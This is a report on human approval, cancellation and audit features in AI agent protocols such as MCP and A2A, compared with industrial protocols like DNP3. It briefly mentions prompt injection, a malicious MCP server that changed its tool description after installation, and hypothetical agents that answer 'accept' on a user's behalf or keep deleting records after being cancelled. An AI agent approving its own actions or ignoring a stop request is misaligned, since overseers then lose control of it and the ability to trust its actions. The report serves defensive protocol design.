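If Maria's agent used one permanent identity with every service, an airline, a pharmacy and a political group could compare their logs and learn a great deal about her. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked logs could help attackers find valuable targets, and that less anonymity could endanger people's safety and discourage whistleblowers. They also point out that an agent can be linked to a person without making the person's name public. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and reveal it only in a dispute.

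But that intermediary would know a lot, a problem South and colleagues also raise with their own design, in which an identity provider could track which services each agent visits. One remedy is to give the agent a different identifier at each service, so that an airline and a pharmacy can't match their records. Another is a credential that lets the agent prove a single fact, such as its permission to spend $400, without revealing other details about its user.

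Both remedies add complexity, and separate identifiers make it harder to notice that one agent is harming many services. That loss matters because Chan and colleagues want agent IDs partly to detect such incidents. Still, a permanent global identifier would be a mistake in a first version, because services would start to rely on it and removing it later could be as difficult as adding authentication to Modbus. A safer first version would let an agent use a different identifier with each service and require it to prove who is responsible for it when an action calls for that.

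## Which human oversight and audit features belong in the first version?

The first version of an agent protocol should define proof that a person approved an action, a stop request that travels down a chain of agents, and an identifier that links the steps of a job. Several programs have to handle each of these features in the same way, so adding them later would be as hard as adding a delegation record. Approval screens, log storage and search tools can wait, because a company can improve those by itself. MCP and A2A already include parts of the three features, but mostly as recommendations.

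### Select-before-operate in DNP3

DNP3 can make a device wait for a second command before it acts. This feature, called select-before-operate, was another response to the flipped bits that had made utilities so insistent on reliability. They demanded such "I tell you twice" functions when they invited bids, according to the DNP Users Group. Opening a circuit breaker this way takes four steps:

1. The master sends a select command that names the breaker and the action.
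2. The outstation checks the command and repeats it back. It arms the output but doesn't activate it yet, as Rockwell Automation's *DNP3 Application Layer function codes* explains.
3. The master checks the reply and sends an operate command with the same details.
4. The outstation opens the breaker if the two commands match and the second arrives in time.

The operate command must be the next request the outstation receives and must arrive within the outstation's own time limit, according to AVEVA's *SELECT and OPERATE* (2021), a help page for plant control software.

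Select-before-operate protects against mistakes but not impostors, because anyone who can send the first command can also send the second. *Man-in-The-Middle Attacks and Defense in a Power System Cyber-Physical Testbed* (2021) notes that an outsider on the line can also alter DNP3 messages in transit. The second command doesn't show that an operator reconsidered the action either, because control software can send both commands after a single click. IEC 61850, the family of standards for substations, has a stricter version in which only the client that selected a device can then operate it, according to Schneider Electric's *Controls with Enhanced Security*.

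Even the protection against errors is optional in DNP3, because the protocol also includes "direct operate", which takes a single command and skips the check. The control software that Software Toolbox describes uses direct operate by default, which reduces traffic.

Agent protocols could borrow the second step. A database server could respond to a deletion request with "this will delete 400 records" and wait for confirmation. If the user wanted to delete 40 test accounts, a person or a simple rule could catch the mistake before any data was lost. This could also stop some prompt injection attacks, as long as the misled model doesn't check the reply itself.

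### What MCP asks of an approval

MCP's closest equivalent is the question that a server can ask the user in the middle of a call. In an example from Model Context Protocol (2026), the question is "Delete 3 files?" The file names are in a separate encoded field that the client simply returns, so a user who sees only the question approves the deletion without knowing which files it covers. A careful server would list them. The specification's sample reply is also weak evidence, since it contains the word "accept" and the requested details but not the name of the person who accepted.

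Most of the other rules on approval are recommendations to the client:

| Rule in MCP | Strength |
|---|---|
| A person can refuse any tool call | SHOULD |
| The application asks the user to confirm operations | SHOULD |
| The client shows the inputs before sending them to the server | SHOULD |
| The server asks for more input before finishing a call | MAY |
| The client distrusts a tool's labels about its own behaviour, unless the server is trusted | MUST |

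Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), the overview page of the November 2025 revision, uses stricter wording. It states that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and the page gives the word its binding meaning only in capitals. The page also states that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level".

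A protocol can define a proof of approval and require servers to refuse calls that lack one, much as MCP already does with access tokens. But no message format can make a person read or understand the approval request.

The NSA found that many MCP products ask users to click "yes" or "allow" before an action, but that some don't support codifying these approvals. An investigator may then have to rely on the user's memory alone.

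### When an approved tool changes

An approval can also go out of date. According to the NSA, a server that the user already trusts can often change what it does, or which data it accesses, without new approval. The user often doesn't learn of the change, whether it is malicious or an ordinary improvement.

MCP allows a server's list of tools to change. The server SHOULD notify subscribed clients when this happens, but the specified notification indicates only that the list changed, so the client has to fetch the list again and compare it with the old one. The rules for this notification don't require the client to ask the user for consent again.

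When the user approves a tool, the client can store a fingerprint of its name, description and schema, then compare it with a fresh one before each call to detect changes. A fingerprint is a short value computed from a text, and almost any change to the text produces a different value. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specification includes such a comparison and grades changes by severity. Grading is sensible because a user who has to approve every corrected spelling mistake will soon stop checking the changes.

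A client or gateway can already check fingerprints of tool descriptions without any change to MCP, so the first version doesn't have to include this check. It would have exposed the malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration, which changed its tool description after installation. But a server can also change the program behind a tool without changing the description, and a fingerprint of the description can't reveal that.

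### An approval that the server can check

To be useful to the server, an approval has to contain more than "accept". EMILIA Protocol's *MCP authorization best practices*, from a small project that promotes its own software, describes a design in which the server checks for a recent approval of "this exact tool, this exact actor, these exact arguments" and for a named person who signed it. It is a good example of the idea, though not evidence that the idea works in practice. A complete approval would need at least:

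- the tool, its inputs and the server the call is for
- the wording that the person saw
- the person's identity and the agent's
- the fingerprint of the tool's description
- an expiry time and a number that works only once
- a signature made with the person's key

Before acting, the server would check the signature, compare the approved inputs with those in the call, and recompute the fingerprint from its current description. If anything differed, it would refuse the call and ask for a new approval.

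The person's key must be stored where the AI application can't use it freely. Otherwise the application could sign approvals in the person's name, just as a DNP3 master could pose as any of its users. A phone or security token could hold the key. Ideally that device would also display the action, because a compromised application could show the user one action and request a signature for another.

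Requiring approval for a weather query would be far too much trouble. The first version only needs to define the format of an approval and let a tool declare that it requires one. Servers could then require approval for deletions and large payments, and every client could supply it.

### Do people read what they approve?

A signed approval proves only that somebody agreed, and research on phones and browsers suggests that people often agree without reading. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) studied how Android users responded to the list of permissions shown before they installed an app. Only 17 percent of participants paid attention to the list, and only 3 percent of those surveyed could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant.

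Akhawe and Felt (2013) examined more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked through about 70 percent of the warnings about faulty certificates, while Firefox users clicked through 33 percent. Warning design may explain part of this gap, but Firefox also remembered earlier exceptions, so its users saw fewer repeated warnings.

Neither study involved AI agents, so their percentages don't apply to agents. But an agent that asks for confirmation before every call would prompt users far more often than a phone does when installing apps, and people probably pay less attention the more often they have to click. The MCP specification recommends confirmation for operations in general in one place and for "sensitive operations" in another. The narrower advice is better because a user who sees two requests a week, each with the number of records to be deleted, is much more likely to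 read them than one who sees fifty a day.

Human approval is therefore a poor substitute for limits that a server can enforce itself. It works best for the few actions that those limits allow but that would be hard to undo.

### What a cancel message promises

A person who approves an action may later want to stop it. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) describes how to cancel an ordinary MCP call, and the method depends on the connection. With a local server, the client sends a cancel message that contains the request's number and can include a reason. Over HTTP, the client closes the response stream and can't give a reason this way. The server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation, so it can't tell whether the user cancelled or the network failed.

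After receiving a cancellation, the server SHOULD stop working on the request, but the work may already be finished, and some requests can't be cancelled. The server also SHOULD NOT send a response, so a user who stops a deletion halfway through may never learn from the server how many records were deleted.

Longer jobs can use an extension described in Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*. The server must acknowledge a cancellation request but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The client may delete its stored data about the task as soon as it sends the request, without checking the outcome. The extension also no longer has a command for listing tasks, because no safe way was found to limit the list to the right client after sessions were removed. A client that crashes before it saves a task's ID therefore has no standard way to find or cancel that task.

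A2A has a list command, which returns the tasks that the caller is allowed to see. It also has a cancel command. The receiving agent attempts to cancel the task, but the A2A Protocol specification states that "success is not guaranteed". Agno's *Cancel Agent Task*, the documentation of one A2A product, also warns that a "canceled" status "does not prove that an active worker has already stopped".

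A task is hardest to stop once an agent has delegated part of it to a second agent. An A2A cancel request applies to one task at one agent. To stop the delegated work, the first agent has to send its own cancel request with a different task ID, but A2A's rules for the cancel command don't require this. The second agent could keep deleting records after the user sees the task marked as cancelled.

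Other systems report outcomes more explicitly. *CancelTask*, part of the defence company Anduril's software for assigning tasks, sends a cancellation to the agent that has the task. The agent must report either that the task is cancelled or why it can't be. Schneider Electric explains that IEC 61850's enhanced controls likewise end each command sequence with a message reporting its termination.

Agent protocols should have required something similar from the start. Each agent should pass a cancellation to every agent it gave work to, then report what those agents had already done. The cancellation can't undo a sent email, but the report shows the user what needs repairing. This requirement would be hard to add later, because one old agent in the middle of a chain could drop the cancellation without anyone noticing.

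### What MCP's Logging feature recorded

When an agent is stopped too late, someone has to find out what happened. The NSA says many MCP products keep minimal logs or none, and it recommends recording every tool call with its exact inputs, the identities involved and, where feasible, a fingerprint of the result. An investigator should be able to follow the sequence of actions across sessions.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had a logging feature, but it was never meant for human oversight or audit. MCP's *Logging* describes how a server could send messages to the client while working on a request. Each message had one of eight severity levels, from "debug" to "emergency", and could contain almost any data. The example message reports a failed database connection. In the July 2026 revision, the server may send these messages only if the client asks for them in that request.

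Log messages also MUST NOT contain personal identifying information. That is a good rule for debugging messages, but it means the feature can't properly record which person asked for a deletion.

The July revision deprecated Logging. Van Gent (2026) argued in *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging* that the feature added work for every client and server and duplicated mature tools. A local server can instead write to standard error, a text output that programs already use for diagnostic messages. A remote server can use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what programs do and how their steps connect.

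Developers could misread the change as permission to log less. Park (2026), in *Introducing MCP 7-28 for AI Application Developers*, stresses that the change "does not mean 'stop logging'" and advises remote servers to keep request logs, audit logs and trace identifiers. Van Gent's proposal was reasonable, and auditors lose little by it. But OpenTelemetry is a general tool, so adopting it doesn't by itself make a server record who approved a deletion.

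### Can trace identifiers replace sessions?

Before July 2026, an investigator could group a client's calls to a server by their session identifier, if the server used one. Trace identifiers let an investigator follow a job through several servers, and Model Context Protocol now documents standard names for the fields that contain them.

The application creates a trace identifier when the user makes a request and attaches it to the first call. Each program that handles the job copies the identifier into its own calls and adds a separate one for its own step. Tracing software can then arrange the steps as a tree, with the user's request at the root.

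This works only if every program in the chain copies the identifier. Long tasks are also hard to trace because they continue after the call that started them has ended. The open-source toolkit in *ext tasks* starts a new trace for such a task and links it to the original call. A2A requests have a free-form metadata field that could hold the identifier, but both agents would have to agree on how to use it.

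Tracing was also designed for finding faults and slow servers, so many companies save money by keeping only a sample of their traces. The trace an auditor needs, the one in which the records disappeared, may not have been kept. A trace identifier also proves nothing about the sender, because any program can copy one or make one up. It can link the steps of a job without sessions, but each entry must still show who acted and who approved the action.

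### Four hundred deleted records

Suppose Daniel looks after a company's customer database and asks his AI assistant to delete 40 test accounts. The assistant uses A2A to give the job to a supplier's data-cleaning agent. That agent calls a delete tool on the company's MCP server with a search pattern that also matches 360 real customers, and the next morning 400 records are missing.

An investigator would start with the database and work backwards. With today's protocols, the logs might contain the following:

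| Log | Who sent the command? | For whom? | With whose approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | The MCP server's account | Nothing | Nothing |
| MCP server | The data-cleaning agent, if it had to log in | The account that approved the agent's token | At most, "accept" without a name |
| Data-cleaning agent | The assistant, if it had to log in | Daniel, if the task mentioned him | Nothing |
| Assistant | The assistant itself | Daniel | Daniel's click, if the application saved it |

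Daniel's approval appears only in the assistant's log, which is the furthest from the damage. To connect the two, the investigator also needs the supplier's log and, without a shared trace identifier, would have to match the entries by time. The trail would be even harder to follow if the agent had used a token issued for another service and the MCP server had accepted it, because the server couldn't have distinguished its clients. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) bans accepting such tokens, partly because doing so weakens the audit trail.

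Even four perfect logs would not settle what Daniel approved. He agreed to delete "the test accounts" before the data-cleaning agent had chosen a search pattern, so he approved the job without ever approving the deletion of 400 records that it led to.

With checkable approvals, the MCP server would count the matching records and refuse to delete them until a person approved that number. The data-cleaning agent would pause its A2A task with the status "input required", and the assistant would show Daniel the question. His signed answer would return the same way. Daniel would probably notice that 400 was ten times too many. If he approved it anyway, the MCP server's log entry could contain his approval, the delegation record and the trace identifier, which would be enough to answer all three questions without the supplier's help.

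The signature matters in this example because the data-cleaning agent is the MCP client. If no signature were required, the agent could answer "accept" to the server's question without asking Daniel.

### The case for leaving audit to gateways

A company could instead put a gateway in front of its MCP servers and have it record everything. The gateway covers old clients and servers without changes to them, and it writes all its entries in one format. An agent compromised by prompt injection can't edit the entries if it has no access to the gateway.

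The July revision of MCP made this easier by letting a gateway read, besides the tool's name, any inputs that the server marks for copying into HTTP headers, such as the region where a database query will run. The protocol warns developers not to mark passwords or personal data this way, because every intermediary can read the headers. Microsoft goes further and specifies a gateway that combines audit with approval and blocks a call whenever one of its own checks fails.

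The NSA is more cautious and describes security proxies that understand MCP as limited and still maturing. These gateways may improve, but they will still miss calls to local servers and be unable to record information that a message never contained. A gateway in front of Daniel's database would log the data-cleaning agent's call in full, but nothing in the log entry would link the call to Daniel.

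Designers can therefore leave storage, search and alerts to gateways and other outside tools, as MCP's maintainers have chosen to do. The approval, the trace identifier and the number of the original permission have to be in the messages. A protocol should require them at least for deletions, payments and tasks that pass through several agents.

### The privacy cost of full logs

A log with the exact inputs of every call can contain a lot of personal data. If the data-cleaning agent deletes accounts by email address, the log will still contain those addresses after the accounts are gone, even if the customers asked the company to erase their data.

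The server could log fingerprints of the inputs instead. An investigator who suspects a certain record was deleted could compute its fingerprint and look for a match. But someone who stole the log could do the same with millions of likely email addresses or phone numbers. Mixing a secret key into the calculation prevents this, as long as the company stores the key separately from the log.

Trace fields also need care. One, called "baggage", lets a program attach data and pass it to every later service. A user's name in that field could reach companies the user has never heard of. A random permission number is safer, because only the company that issued it can connect it to a person.

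A manager could also use approval records to monitor employees. The records show when Daniel was working, which approval requests his assistant sent him and how quickly he clicked. A company can limit this monitoring by restricting who may read the records. It can also delete the full inputs after a few weeks and keep only a record of who acted, for whom and with whose approval, unless the law requires it to keep more.

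## How can a security feature be made compulsory in practice?

Writing "must" in a specification is rarely enough to get a security feature used. Someone also has to test for it, withdraw the insecure alternative, refuse to buy products without it or make it a legal duty. In industry, these pressures have mostly been weak. MCP has stricter rules on testing and on retiring old features, but they mainly affect the software development kits. The owner of each server still decides whether callers have to log in.

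### Must, should and may

*Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997) defines the capitalised words that MCP and many other specifications use. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD a recommendation and MAY a truly optional feature. A program that has an optional feature MUST still work with one that lacks it, except for the feature itself. This rule suits a convenience such as compression, but when authentication is optional it pushes developers towards an insecure fallback, because a secure program ought to reject one that lacks authentication.

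The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) requires all its standard protocols to include strong security, but whoever deploys a protocol may switch it off. Schiller (2002), in *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (RFC 3365), called this the difference between "MUST implement" and "MUST use". Schiller traced the rule to a 1995 meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, where members agreed to standardise the best security available, regardless of national policies.

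Schiller also rejected the reasoning behind the first versions of Modbus and MCP, that a protocol for a protected environment needs no security. Protocols that run over TCP/IP tend to end up on the internet whatever their designers intended, and Schiller warned, "By the time we realize this deployment, it is too late." In one of Schiller's examples, which could have come from an industrial plant, messages open and close a building's heating vents. These messages don't need to be secret, but they do need authentication, or an intruder could change the temperature.

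MCP is not an IETF standard, and its authorization scheme would not meet this rule because developers may leave it out of their software. Under the rule, the server software for a public weather service would have to include a login feature, but the service's owner could turn it off.

But software that supports security may still run without it, as the 2020 scan of OPC UA servers showed.

### Who can change the rules for agents?

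Anthropic donated MCP in 2025 to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. Google had given A2A directly to the Linux Foundation that June. MCP's Core Maintainers make its technical decisions and review proposals every two weeks. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* would require anyone who wanted to make authorization mandatory to write a formal proposal, persuade a working group to sponsor it and build a working prototype. Proposals outside the roadmap's priorities wait longer and must meet a higher standard.

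Neither the foundations nor the maintainers can make a server's owner follow the result. The US standards agency NIST can't either, because its standards for agents would be voluntary. NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026. Its early output included a request for information on agent security and a concept paper on agent identity. Both invited comments but set no requirements that a product could be tested against.

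### Conformance tests

The DNP Users Group's tests check whether outstations follow the DNP3 standard, mainly so that products from different manufacturers work together. The group's *Testing Policy* lets a manufacturer run the tests itself or hire an independent facility, which the group doesn't assess. The policy recommends an independent test every one to two years but sets no schedule. It also accepts test versions as old as 2003, four years before Secure Authentication existed.

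Newer versions of the certification procedure may not have helped much. The revision history in the DNP Users Group's *DNP3 Intelligent Electronic Device (IED) Certification Procedure* (2022) goes back to 1999 and records many new tests, including several for select-before-operate, but doesn't mention Secure Authentication. This may be changing, since the group lists an expanded certification program among its recent developments.

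Tests also came late for the related protocol IEC 60870-5. The International Electrotechnical Commission published a security specification for it in August 2009 (IEC, 2009) and test cases nine years later (IEC, 2018).

Under a 2026 rule, the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project can't finalise a change to the protocol's observable behaviour until it has a test for that change. Each proposal needs a file that matches every MUST and SHOULD in it to a check, or explains why there is none. The maintainers wanted the rule because late tests sometimes revealed that two supposedly compliant software development kits behaved differently.

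DNP3 would have benefited from such a rule. Its standard left unclear whether a device must reject repeated sequence numbers, and anyone writing a test would have noticed the ambiguity before the standard came out.

How much MCP's rule achieves depends on the wording of each requirement:

| Requirement in an MCP proposal | What happens in testing |
|---|---|
| MUST or MUST NOT | A program that breaks it fails the check |
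| SHOULD or SHOULD NOT | A program that ignores it gets a warning |
| MAY | No check needed |
| A rule about what the client displays | The proposal's sponsor may exclude it |
| Advice on making a program more secure internally | Exempt |

Most of MCP's rules on human approval are recommendations, and several concern what the user sees. A client that never asks anyone to confirm a deletion could therefore pass the tests with a warning at most. The rule requiring tests isn't retroactive, so older authorization requirements may have no test unless somebody volunteers to write one.

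An official Model Context Protocol software kit must pass all of the tests to qualify for the top tier and 80 percent to qualify for the second, and it can lose its tier if tests fail for four weeks in a row. But nobody has to test a deployed server. Because authorization is optional, a developer can use a kit that scores 100 percent to build a server that is open to everyone.

### Retiring the old version

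Developers can't choose an insecure option once the software no longer contains it. Under the Model Context Protocol's deprecation policy, a deprecation must name a replacement or state that none is needed, and the feature can't be removed until at least twelve months after the release of the revision that deprecates it. Meanwhile, top-tier software development kits must mark the feature as deprecated in their code and should warn developers whose programs use it. The twelve-month period can be shortened to ninety days only if the feature has a published security advisory or known attacks and the problem can't be fixed in place.

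The Core Maintainers have to decide whether to remove a deprecated feature when they prepare a release, and a feature can stay deprecated for years. Kits may continue to support it after the specification drops it. The project's documents also give different timelines for removing the old HTTP connection method, which most of the exposed servers TrendAI found were using. The policy allowed removal after three months, but the project promised a year in its Model Context Protocol release announcement.

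Even so, MCP has a procedure and a minimum date, whereas industrial protocols often support insecure modes with no end date. *Secure Deployment of Industrial Communication Protocols*, published in April 2026 by FieldComm Group, ODVA, OPC Foundation and PI, which maintain such protocols, recommends turning on built-in security where it exists. It also accepts that a plant may disable some of it to communicate with older devices, if other barriers reduce the risk. When equipment lasts 25 years, such an exception can easily become permanent.

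Deprecation without removal may not achieve much. Many OPC UA servers still relied on SHA-1 years after its deprecation.

Companies have the same problem with their own tools. *MCP Just Handed You a Deprecation Policy. Steal It* (Nwodo, 2026) describes teams that add a better version of a tool and leave the old one running without an owner. Agents continue to call the old version and get slightly wrong answers that nobody notices. Nwodo recommends giving every tool a named owner, a version and a published retirement period. This is one practitioner's experience, but it fits Tiwari's account of internal tools that nobody had touched.

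### What buyers can demand

CISA's *Secure by Demand* (2025), written with eleven partner agencies, lists twelve things that plant owners should look for when they buy OT products. Manufacturers have often left out several of these or sold them as extras. The right-hand column below adapts four of the twelve to agent software.

| What CISA advises plants to look for | A similar question for a seller of agent software |
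|---|---|
| Logging in the basic version, not as a paid extra | Does the cheapest plan record every tool call, with the user and any approval? |
| Older insecure protocols switched off by default | Does a new server refuse callers without credentials until we decide otherwise? |
| Expired certificates that raise an alarm but don't stop critical processes | What happens if a token expires halfway through a job? |
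| Control over the product without depending on the vendor | Can we export the logs and cancel an agent's access ourselves? |

The NSA's guidance on MCP could supply more questions.

CISA also explains why new equipment often arrives with its security switched off. Manufacturers want it to work with the buyer's old devices, and the buyer then never finds a good time to switch security on. CISA would prefer equipment that starts out secure and falls back to a weaker protocol only for a device that can't do better. The equipment could also contain a small gateway that translates for the old device. The fallback needs care because an attacker may pretend not to understand the stronger protocol, as Thaler warned.

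A waterworks that buys eight PLCs a year has little influence over a manufacturer, but many utilities using the same contract wording would have much more. The DNP Users Group scheduled a Utility Council to launch in May 2026, which could help utilities agree on that wording.

Large companies that pay for AI applications are in a stronger position because they can put these questions to a handful of suppliers. But a developer who downloads a free MCP server doesn't sign a contract or talk to a salesperson, so a company's purchasing rules cover such servers only if they apply to free software too.

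### European law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes security a condition for selling hardware and software in the EU. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, and manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products will then have to be secure by default, control access and protect commands from tampering, where the manufacturer's risk assessment shows that these requirements apply.

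FieldComm Group, ODVA, OPC Foundation and PI point out that the Act covers products, not protocols. The Modbus Organization can keep publishing plain Modbus, but a company that sells a PLC using it will have to justify that choice. The four organisations argue that older protocols for serial and similar links can rely on isolated networks. They cite a passage in the Act under which certain requirements don't apply where a product has to work with others. Many of their members sell equipment that uses these older protocols, so they have an interest in this reading, and regulators may take a stricter view.

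Existing equipment is a bigger gap. A product that reached the market before 11 December 2027 has to meet the security requirements only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date. A waterworks could therefore install a plain Modbus PLC in 2026 and run it for its full 25-year life.

A company that sells an MCP server as a program for customers to install would normally have to comply with the Act. The Act may not cover a remote server that a company offers only as an online service, and it exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. Many of the open servers in the scans probably belong to one of these two groups.

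The EU AI Act deals more directly with oversight, but its rules on logging and human control cover only "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants and safety components in the supply of water or electricity. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can override and stop them, and to take account of people's tendency to rely too much on their output. An agent that controls chlorine dosing might count as high-risk, but Maria's travel assistant and Daniel's database assistant probably would not.

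These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI in products that certain other EU safety laws already cover. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The exact dates are in the Act's current text.

The AI Act doesn't regulate protocols either, so MCP and A2A can leave out a reliable stop request without violating the Act. But a company that builds a high-risk system from several agents has to be able to stop the whole system, which is much easier if the protocol supports it. The law could therefore create demand for the oversight features that the protocols lack.

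### Do early requirements freeze mistakes?

Developers learn what a protocol needs by using it, so a requirement written too early may lock in the wrong design. MCP's March 2025 revision, for example, added batching, which let a program send several messages together, and the next revision removed it three months later. Under the present policy, removing it would take at least a year. The maintainers also added Tasks to the core as an experiment in November 2025, then redesigned it as an extension after companies had used it in production. Anyone who had built on the first design had to migrate.

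This is a good argument against fixing a method too early, but a much weaker one against requiring a function. Bradner wrote that MUST shouldn't impose a particular method where programs can work together without it. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly sets what CISA calls "technology-neutral" requirements. MCP could require every remote server to refuse unknown callers unless its owner has chosen to admit them, without mentioning OAuth. That requirement would have stayed valid through every change to MCP's login scheme since March 2025. It would also be easy to test by sending a request without credentials to a newly installed server.

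Requiring a security function without specifying a method isn't enough when two programs have never dealt with each other. If a server accepts only certificates and a client supports only OAuth, both may satisfy the requirement and still be unable to connect. A2A has this weakness because it lets agents publish their login methods without requiring one that all of them support. The IETF's solution is to make at least one method mandatory to implement, so that any two programs share a method.

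That common method may turn out to be flawed, as version 2 of DNP3's Secure Authentication did, but MCP could replace a flawed method more easily than DNP3 could.

Some features, such as a delegation chain across several companies, may need a trial before anyone can write a sensible requirement. The Model Context Protocol maintainers plan to let new capabilities settle as optional extensions before they move into the specification, "if ever". There is no hurry for convenience features, but if a security feature works only when everyone has it, the maintainers should set a date for deciding whether to make it compulsory, because the installed base grows while they wait.
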